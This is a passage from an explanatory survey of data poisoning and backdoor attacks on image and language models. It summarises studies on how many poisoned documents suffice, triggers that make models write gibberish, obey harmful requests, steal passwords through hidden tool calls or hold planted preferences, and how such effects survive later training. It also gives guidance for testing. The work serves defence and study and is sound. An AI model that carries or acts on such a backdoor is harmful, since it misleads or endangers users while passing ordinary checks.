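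The attack succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures altered, compared with 1.25% for feature collision in the same set-up. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the attack succeeded 80% of the time after altering 0.05% of the pictures by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

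"Witches' Brew" also reports a test on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains models for customers without revealing how. After training on a poisoned copy of ImageNet, the model ranked the attacker's chosen label for the target image among its five most likely answers in all five runs, but ranked it first in only one. The test used a single target, so it shows that the attack can affect a system the attacker knows little about, but not how often it would succeed.

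### How to read an attack paper

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, examined whether published attacks worked outside the conditions their inventors had chosen. They began by reproducing four attacks in roughly the original conditions, and got these success rates:

- 92% for feature collision
- 88% for convex polytope, a method from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons
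- 86% for a clean-label backdoor
- 69% for a hidden-trigger backdoor, in which the poisoned pictures do not visibly contain the trigger

They then changed one condition at a time. Their results make a useful checklist for anyone reading a new attack paper.

| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did the victim train in a normal way? | With the usual algorithm for image networks and randomly flipped and cropped pictures, feature collision fell to 51% and convex polytope to 19% |
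| Do people use this kind of network? | The hidden-trigger backdoor fell to as low as 18% on ResNet-18, a more common design than the original |
| Did the attacker know the victim's network? | Three of the attacks fell below 20% when the victim used a different design |
| Do the poisoned examples really look clean? | One "cat" was unrecognisable, and all four attacks did worse when the researchers limited the changes to 8 brightness levels |
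| Does the target have to look exactly the same? | Feature collision fell to 7% when the researchers flipped the target picture left to right |
| Who chose the classes? | Some papers used a single pair, such as ship and frog, and success changed dramatically with random pairs |
| Was the fine-tuning data new to the model? | Three of the attacks had reused pretraining data, and most did worse on separate data |
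| Does the paper give both poison count and poison rate? | At a fixed rate of 1%, success varied with the size of the dataset and followed no consistent pattern |
| How many independent trials were there? | The original papers used as few as ten |

The flipped picture matters most for physical objects, because an attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car cannot control the angle from which the camera sees it.

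The number of trials determines how precise a success rate is. If an attack succeeds in a share p of N independent trials, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

For an attack that works half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is 16 percentage points with ten trials and 5 points with 100. Repeated training runs on the same target are not fully independent. Geiping and colleagues trained eight networks for each of ten targets, so their 80 runs provide less information about how the attack would do on other targets than 80 independent trials would.

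The checklist can make attacks look weaker than they are, because attackers can adapt. In one of Geiping and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 33% when the victim randomly shifted and flipped the training images, but rose to 91% when the attacker planned for these changes.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested six attacks under identical conditions. Against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time, and the other five attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. But on a harder set of pictures, a later version of the convex polytope attack succeeded 44% of the time against networks trained from scratch. When the developer retrained only the last layer, that attack succeeded every time if the attacker knew the network and 10.5% of the time otherwise. A developer who builds on a public model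 is therefore much more vulnerable than one whose network is secret.

### How a backdoor forms

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with pictures of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training pictures, brightened one pixel or a small pattern in the corner of each copy, and raised the copy's label by one, so that a 3 was labeled as a 4. They then trained a standard network on both the originals and the copies.

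The backdoored network had an error rate of 0.48% on ordinary digits, slightly lower than a clean network's 0.50%, but it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time on digits with the trigger. A developer who tested it only on ordinary digits would have had no reason to reject it.

A simplified model shows why the backdoor costs so little. Suppose the model's score for the attacker's label is

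score = w · x + v × s

where x describes the ordinary content of the picture and s is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight v is the strength of the link between the trigger and the label. In a clean picture s is 0, so v has no effect on the score and the picture contributes nothing to the gradient for v. The poisoned pictures alone decide its value. This is an extreme case of a direction in which the clean data do not constrain the weights.

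If clean examples also contain the trigger, linking it to the attacker's label makes the model less accurate on them. Suppose the trigger is a common word that appears in 4,950 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones. Only 1% of the examples with the word support the attacker's label, which is weak evidence for the link. If the word appeared in only ten clean examples, the figure would be 83%. For a backdoor, the poison rate among examples that contain the trigger can therefore matter more than the rate in the whole dataset.

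A real network is not given s, so it has to learn to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger. In networks they trained to recognise US traffic signs, they found three groups of neurons in a late layer that were active only when the trigger was present.

The triggers for the traffic signs were stickers about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker wanted the network to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. The table compares the clean network with three backdoored ones.

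| Trigger | Accuracy, all normal signs | Accuracy, normal speed-limit signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A reader needs both the clean accuracy and the attack success rate. A network that classified every sign as a speed-limit sign would have a success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy would be too low for it to be useful. The overall accuracy also does not show the loss of 4 to 12 points on speed-limit signs, so comparing accuracy class by class might have raised suspicion.

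The attacker in this study both supplied the data and ran the training. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change settings such as the step size to get the training to work. An outsider who only contributes data could not change those settings.

### False beliefs in language models

A language model can learn to produce false claims or biased preferences without any trigger. If its training text repeatedly claims that a vaccine is dangerous or that one company's products are better than a rival's, the model may repeat that claim to anyone who asks. Models that handle both pictures and text have a similar weakness. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model write about one concept when given a picture of another.

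Alber, Oermann and colleagues tested the effect of medical misinformation in training data in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, where Oermann is a neurosurgeon, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, using AI-written misinformation. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The 2,000 poisoned articles cost $5 to generate.

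The $5 covered writing the articles but not getting them into a real training set. Most of the poisoned model's output was no more harmful than before, but even a small increase in harmful advice could affect many people if it came from a popular chatbot.

TechSpot reported that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried. One likely reason is that such benchmarks cover all of medicine, so few questions concern any one subject. Many are also multiple choice, which is a different task from writing advice. Changing the prompts and further training on instructions did not remove the harm.

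The researchers had more success with a check on the model's output. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) also gives its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, as 85.7%. The two figures imply that more than one in seven of its warnings were false alarms. The check works with any model, but only on subjects that the graph covers.

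*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from this study that benchmark performance cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe. It advises developers to test directly for planted misinformation.

Poisoned fine-tuning data can have a much larger effect. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on clean and on poisoned answers about real patients' notes. The table shows how often each version gave certain advice.

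| Advice | Original GPT-4o | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get vaccinated | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Take a dangerous combination of drugs | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Have an MRI scan | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

These versions were trained only on poisoned examples of the task. When Yang and colleagues mixed in clean data, the attack worked well only if a substantial share of the data was poisoned, so the results apply to a customer or insider who controls most of a fine-tuning set.

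The researchers describe the poisoned models' benchmark scores as similar to those of the clean models, which is mostly right. But the model that discouraged vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. Ordinary variation between training runs still could. A developer without the clean model would have had no reason to find 69.9% suspicious.

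### Bias against speakers of a dialect

Poison can also make a model treat some users worse than others. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) studied this in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* using African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. They added AAVE prompts with toxic or stereotyped answers to a fine-tuning set. They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in Standard American English, and scored the answers' toxicity with a program called Detoxify.

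Abbas and colleagues call the dialect a trigger. Unlike an ordinary trigger, it needs no action from the attacker, because people activate it by writing as they normally do. To a tester, the attack therefore looks much like a targeted attack on a group of users.

The table gives the toxicity scores for two sizes of Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. The runs with poison rates of 0.33%, 0.66% and 1.31% used about four times as much clean data as the other runs.

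| Poison rate | Poison count | 1B model, AAVE | 1B model, SAE | 3B model, AAVE | 3B model, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.33% | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.66% | 100 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.31% | 200 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 200 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |

Answers to the AAVE prompts were more toxic in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. The other patterns are less convincing. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the 3B model had the higher AAVE score at only three of the six poison rates. The clean 3B model also scored higher than four of the six poisoned 3B models. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how much of this variation is noise.

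The toxicity scores also missed politely worded prejudice. When Abbas and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers, it flagged stereotypes in many that Detoxify had rated as harmless. At a poison rate of 0.1%, Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had an AAVE toxicity score of only 0.7, but GPT-4o flagged stereotypes in 34% of its answers. But that share stayed between 32% and 42% at every poison rate, and the published table has no GPT-4o result for the clean Qwen model, so the poison may have caused little of the stereotyping. The clean model might have produced similar answers, or GPT-4o might have flagged too many.

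### Planning the tests

The threat model determines which subjects to test. A general-purpose assistant might need tests on competing products, medicines, public figures and groups of people, as well as requests it should refuse. Subjects with little training text deserve extra attention.

The test questions should resemble what users ask, and most should be open-ended. Pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect are especially useful. To test for a preference between two companies, a tester can ask for a comparison and then swap the order of the names, in case the model favours whichever comes first. The tester can also write the same request in two dialects to look for bias against a group.

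Like tests for general damage, each of these tests also needs a matched clean model for comparison. The model from before fine-tuning is a poor substitute, because clean fine-tuning changes behaviour too. In Yang and colleagues' study, Llama-2 70B recommended vaccination in 8.0% of cases before fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning raised this to 86.6%, while poisoned fine-tuning lowered it to 2.5%. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would have shown a difference of 5.5 percentage points instead of 84.1.

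A tester who suspects a particular trigger should try it on the clean model as well. Gu and colleagues did this with the yellow square, in a version of the attack meant to cause any wrong answer.

| | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal signs | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy on signs with the sticker | 82.0% | 1.3% |

The sticker lowered the clean network's accuracy by 8 points, perhaps because it covered part of the sign or looked unfamiliar. It lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 85 points, so the backdoor accounts for about 77 of them.

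Near-trigger controls are inputs that resemble the suspected trigger, such as a sticker of the same size in another colour or a phrase with one word changed. If only the exact trigger causes the behaviour, a backdoor is the likely explanation. If near-triggers also cause it in the clean model, the model may just handle unusual inputs badly. A backdoor can also respond to variants of its trigger, so if near-triggers cause the behaviour only in the suspect model, that still suggests poisoning. These controls require a suspected trigger, and finding an unknown one takes other methods.

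The number of samples depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3 ÷ p samples, where p is the fraction of outputs that show it. A behaviour that occurs in 1 of 100 outputs takes about 300 samples, and one that occurs in 1 of 1,000 takes about 3,000. If none of the 3,000 samples shows the behaviour, the tester can be fairly confident that its rate is below 0.1%, but only for the kind of prompt tested. If the tester divides the 3,000 samples equally among 30 subjects, each subject gets 100, which gives a 95% chance of detecting only behaviours that occur in at least about 3% of answers on that subject.

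Seeing the behaviour once is not enough to show poisoning if the clean model also shows it occasionally. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a tester needs about 23,500 outputs from each model. Small changes in common behaviour can be just as hard to detect. Suppose 10% of a clean model's answers about vaccines are harmful. Detecting a rise of 4.8 percentage points, to 14.8%, takes about 740 answers from each model, while detecting a relative rise of 4.8%, to 10.48%, takes more than 60,000.

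Checking thousands of outputs requires an automatic judge, which also makes mistakes. If one in 1,000 outputs is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag about three harmful outputs and 30 harmless ones in a sample of 3,000. It would also flag about 30 harmless outputs from the clean model, so the totals would hardly differ and someone would have to read the flagged answers.

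## How many poisoned documents a language model tolerates

Larger language models usually train on more text, so it matters whether an attack depends on the poison count or the poison rate. Suppose an attack needs to poison 0.1% of the training tokens and the average poisoned document has 1,680 tokens. The attacker would need about 7,000 documents for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion, and 6 million for one trained on 10 trillion. The size of their training sets would protect large models. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, extra data doesn't protect the model, and a bigger crawl also takes in more pages where strangers can post text.

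### Seventy-two training runs

Researchers used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, an amount known as Chinchilla-optimal because an earlier study found that it makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran everything with three seeds:

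8 × 3 × 3 = 72 runs

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, for example, can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

The researchers tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text it generated. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model by the end of training, and the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger. With 100, the attack failed.

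The 250 documents contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The table shows how thinly these were spread in the Chinchilla-optimal runs.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
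| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

If success had depended on the poisoning rate, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The comparison between sizes is weakened because the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden the effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the data partly address this by changing the amount of clean text while keeping the model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well across these runs, but they cover only a fourfold range. They don't test a small model trained on a very large amount of text, which many developers now build.

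### Why separate training steps may matter

Because gibberish is a crude behaviour, Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, which requires it to keep writing sensible text. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a published copy that its developers had saved halfway through training.

In one set of runs, the poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar after the same number of poisoned examples, even though the low-rate runs had processed far more clean text by then.

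The model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when they made up a larger share of a batch. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. Ten poisoned examples in one batch share a single step and are largely redundant, while spreading them over ten batches produces ten steps. An attacker who scatters a few hundred documents across the web would seldom have two in the same batch, so nearly every document would get its own step.

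The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because in another experiment just four steps on batches made up entirely of poison produced a strong backdoor. Those steps used about 4,100 examples in total. The experiment started from three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. With the step size held constant, the amount of earlier clean training did not affect how quickly the model learned the backdoor.

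Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor over at least 1,700 steps. Three ways of mixing in the poison had all brought the success rate close to 100%, yet the backdoors faded at different speeds, and the one that dropped fastest at first later had a higher success rate than another. Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain the pattern. Because backdoors can fade, creating one can take fewer poisoned documents than keeping it until training ends, particularly if most of the poison comes early.

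### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning let Souly and colleagues test dilution over a wider range while keeping the model fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the German backdoor. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 0.09% of the largest dataset.

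The required count did rise very slightly. For Llama, the researchers fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

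Training settings had a much bigger effect than the amount of clean data. Cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. Poison at the end worked well with a constant learning rate if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end of training.

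The Llama experiment provides limited evidence about dilution because the clean data that the researchers increased a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions. For each poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse. Half of all the harmful requests were therefore poisoned in every run, however large the dataset became. Adding thousands of refusals, or harmful requests that contained the trigger but were refused, would have tested the attack more severely.

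### When the rate decides

Some changes to a model do depend on the poison rate. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) wanted to give a model a hidden liking for a subject such as Catholicism. They told another model to love the subject and had it write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject. A model fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even after the researchers filtered the data further.

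To compare the effects of poison count and poison rate, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples. They then asked the model about its favourite things and counted how often it mentioned Catholicism. Putting 2,000 poisoned answers in the smaller dataset worked as well as putting 4,000 in the larger one, which doubled the count but kept the rate at 40%.

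The type of question also mattered. Training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended questions, all poisoned, led the model to mention Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended questions. Draganov and colleagues suspect that open-ended questions give a preference more room to affect the wording. The number or proportion of poisoned examples alone doesn't capture this difference, since two poisoned examples can carry very different amounts of the attacker's signal.

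In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data controlled different parts of the same attack. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to use software tools and, after a certain date, to make an extra tool call that stole the user's passwords. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The backdoor never reached their 90% standard with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were 49% of the data, but commonly reached it with about 1,000 or more.

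Whether the backdoor stayed hidden depended on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Of the 36 successful runs with no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 produced models that misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker therefore needs enough poison to create the backdoor but not so much that the model often misbehaves without the trigger. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so the study does not show what would happen with a very large clean dataset.

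### A rare rule or a broad tendency

One possible explanation for these results is that clean data counteract some changes but not others. The clean data contain nothing about what should follow a rare trigger, so they do not counteract a rule about it. A liking for a religion or a country, however, may affect thousands of ordinary answers, and training on each clean answer moves the model back towards its usual behaviour.

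A small model shows how this could work. Let v be the strength of the behaviour, with 0 for normal and 1 for what the poison teaches. Suppose that a share c of the clean examples has any bearing on it. At a poison rate of ε, training minimises

ε(v − 1)² + (1 − ε) c v²

and the lowest point is at

v = ε ÷ (ε + (1 − ε)c)

Here v is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of poisoned and relevant clean examples. For a broad tendency, nearly all clean examples are relevant, so c is close to 1 and v is close to the poison rate ε. Both 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 and 4,000 in 10,000 therefore give 0.4. For a trigger that never appears in the clean data, no clean examples are relevant, so c is 0 and v is 1 at any poison rate.

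The influence-function formula does not apply to that last case, because the clean loss is flat there.

With c at 0, a single poisoned document would eventually be enough. But pretraining goes through most of its text only once and then stops, so there must also be enough poisoned documents to move v most of the way to 1. That would explain why an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned documents and why that number barely depends on the amount of clean text.

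The results from *SilentCall* are consistent with this. The model needed a certain number of poisoned examples to learn what to do when the trigger was present, while its behaviour on ordinary requests, which the clean examples also covered, depended on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

Work on ordinary facts gives some further support. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million weights learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Once the share passed 30%, it began to learn them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the loss most. The biographies take a lot of capacity to store, and each one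 helps only when that person comes up, which is rare. By the same reasoning, a rule such as "after this trigger, expect random tokens" should be easy to learn, because it takes very little capacity and reduces the loss on hundreds of tokens each time it applies.

Memorisation experiments are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, each up to 256 times, into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. These were also isolated items, and the researchers had removed matching documents from the rest of the data. Yet on nearly all their tests, models with 8 billion weights remembered the texts less well when the same number of copies was spread through the larger set.

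Forgetting between copies could explain the difference. The finished model had forgotten texts that Wei and colleagues inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered texts from the last quarter better than usual. With 64 copies, the average gap between them was 1.6 billion tokens in the smaller set and 7.8 billion in the larger. In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, the gap never went much above 1 billion. Backdoors may therefore start to depend on the rate as well once the poisoned documents are far enough apart for the model to forget one before it reaches the next.

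The hypothesis also rests on comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Draganov and colleagues used fine-tuning, a faint signal and a poison rate thousands of times higher than any in the pretraining runs. A fairer test would teach one model the same preference with and without a trigger, and vary the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in both cases.

### Three pictures in three million

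Image-text models showed the same pattern several years earlier, including a point at which a fixed number of poisoned examples was no longer enough. In these models, one network turns pictures into lists of numbers and another does the same for captions. Training on captioned pictures brings each picture's numbers close to those of its caption. The trained model can then label a picture by finding the description whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

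Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attached misleading captions to copies of one picture and trained models on data that included them. With three poisoned examples among 3 million, the model chose the attacker's label for the picture, from 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned examples in a different dataset of 15 million, the success rate was 20%.

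The poison rate was one in a million in both cases, so neither the count nor the rate predicts this drop. But each figure comes from 32 models, and the gap between them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The collections also differed in ways other than size.

The small number of poisoned examples is less surprising given that the models went through the data 30 times, so three examples amounted to 90 exposures. In pretraining, a language model is usually trained on each document once. The target was also a single picture, and the model would have learned little from the clean data about the right description for it.

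Carlini and Terzis tested backdoors that had to work on any picture with a small patch in it, varying the size of one dataset from 50,000 to 3 million examples. With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack was equally strong at every size. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million examples but weaker at 2 and 3 million. They concluded that a dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as it contains enough poisoned pictures.

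An attack's success rate can stay constant across the tested amounts of clean data and still change beyond them. Anyone who had tested 75 poisoned pictures only up to a million examples, a twentyfold range, would have concluded that the amount of clean data made no difference. The 250 poisoned documents kept working over a 43-fold range, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, but a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would extend that range by a further factor of nearly 40.

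### Why 250 is not a safe limit

The figure of 250 comes from tests of one behaviour, one document design and three numbers of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the real minimum for their attack could be anywhere in that range. Other attacks have worked with far fewer examples, and some have failed with far more.

| Study | What the poison taught | Count that failed | Count that worked |
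|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Wrong label for one picture | – | 3, in 40% of trials |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Switching to German | – | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden tool call | Below 750 | About 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command | 250 | 50,000, in at most 21% of test prompts |

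The last row is from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which poisoned the pretraining data of models that later learned to operate a computer. Each model had 32 attempts at every prompt, and a prompt counted as a success for the attacker if the model ran the attacker's command at least once. With 250 poisoned documents, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights never ran the command. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4%. With 50,000, the 1.7-billion model ran the command on 20.8% of prompts, but the 4-billion model, which was trained on more clean text, ran it on only 0.8%.

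That last comparison is weak evidence of dilution, because each figure comes from a single training run and results at higher poison rates varied a lot between seeds. The researchers also measured success after clean post-training, so some backdoors may have formed and then faded.

The number of poisoned examples needed also varies between models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained only a small set of added weights, and its backdoor became reliable at about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across model sizes. Backdoors that caused wrong classifications worked almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion weights but at most 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable to backdoors that switched off refusals.

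Counting poisoned documents can mislead because documents vary in length. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted had only about 50 tokens each, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the poison in the pretraining experiment. If the amount of poisoned text matters most, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set. If the number of separate training steps that include poison matters more, 250 might be enough. The pretraining runs did not vary document length, so they cannot show which matters more.

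Real poison is also unlikely to be spread evenly through training, because a campaign may last a few weeks and a developer may train on some sources early and others late. In the fine-tuning tests, random placement worked better for the attacker than putting all the poison at the start or the end. None of the 72 pretrained models went through the full post-training that turns a model into an assistant, so affecting a finished product could take more poisoned documents.

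A developer who wants a figure for their own pipeline has to measure it, by varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately and using several seeds for each combination. *SilentCall* reports four runs at one setting near the threshold that ended with almost the same training loss but had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so one seed is not enough. A small pilot run also cannot show how much the model would forget between poisoned documents in a full run, because the pilot's documents are much closer together. With 250 poisoned documents, a pilot on 10 billion tokens has one every 40 million tokens, while a full run on 10 trillion has one every 40 billion.

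## Checking whether the effect survives later training

A language model changes a great deal between pretraining and release, so a test result from one stage may not hold at the next. Clean post-training can remove behaviour learned from poisoned data, hide it without removing it, or bring out behaviour that earlier tests could not show.

### What clean training does to a backdoor

As in gradient matching, the effect of a training step depends on how two gradients line up. Training on clean examples weakens the backdoor if their gradient points opposite to the one that would strengthen it, and leaves the backdoor about the same if the two gradients are unrelated. Clean examples seem more likely to oppose the backdoor when they resemble the inputs it works on. Thousands of refusals of harmful requests may therefore weaken a backdoor that makes a model obey such requests, but hardly affect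 one that makes it write gibberish.

Reinforcement learning can also leave the effect of poisoning in place, because the model learns only from responses it produces during training. If no training task contains the trigger, nothing prompts the model to misbehave, so the scoring program has no misbehavior to penalize.

Fine-tuning can also reveal a backdoor. A base model continues text and has not yet learned the format of user requests. If the poison taught it how to answer a request, the behaviour may not appear until fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests.

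### Four behaviours followed through post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data and tested whether the effects survived clean post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. Each poisoned model learned one of four behaviours. It then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on helpful and safe answers and preference training (DPO) on the same datasets.

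| What the poison taught | Needs a trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, most clearly in the larger models |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Survived, as a consistent bias |

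Zhang and colleagues counted an effect as having survived if the model showed any measurable difference from an unpoisoned one, so the term covers both a modest bias towards one brand of printer and gibberish on every prompt. They measured the bias by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to two answers, not by counting how often it wrote the biased one.

The poison changed the model even though the third behaviour failed. When the trigger was present, the model's text often broke down into incoherent repetition. A safety classifier doesn't count this as harmful, so a tester who looked only for harmful answers would have missed the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the data in a full training run, may have had too little training to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. Hubinger and colleagues had found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024)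 that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a lot of malicious data.

To find the lowest rate that worked, Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The effect survived post-training at rates down to 0.001%, or a million tokens. That is about twice as much poison as in the 250-document experiment, where nobody checked whether the effect survived.

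The other three behaviours have results only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which is a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could reach this rate through Wikipedia alone, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source collection and an attacker might alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up a far smaller share of Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.004%.

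### A backdoor that appeared during fine-tuning

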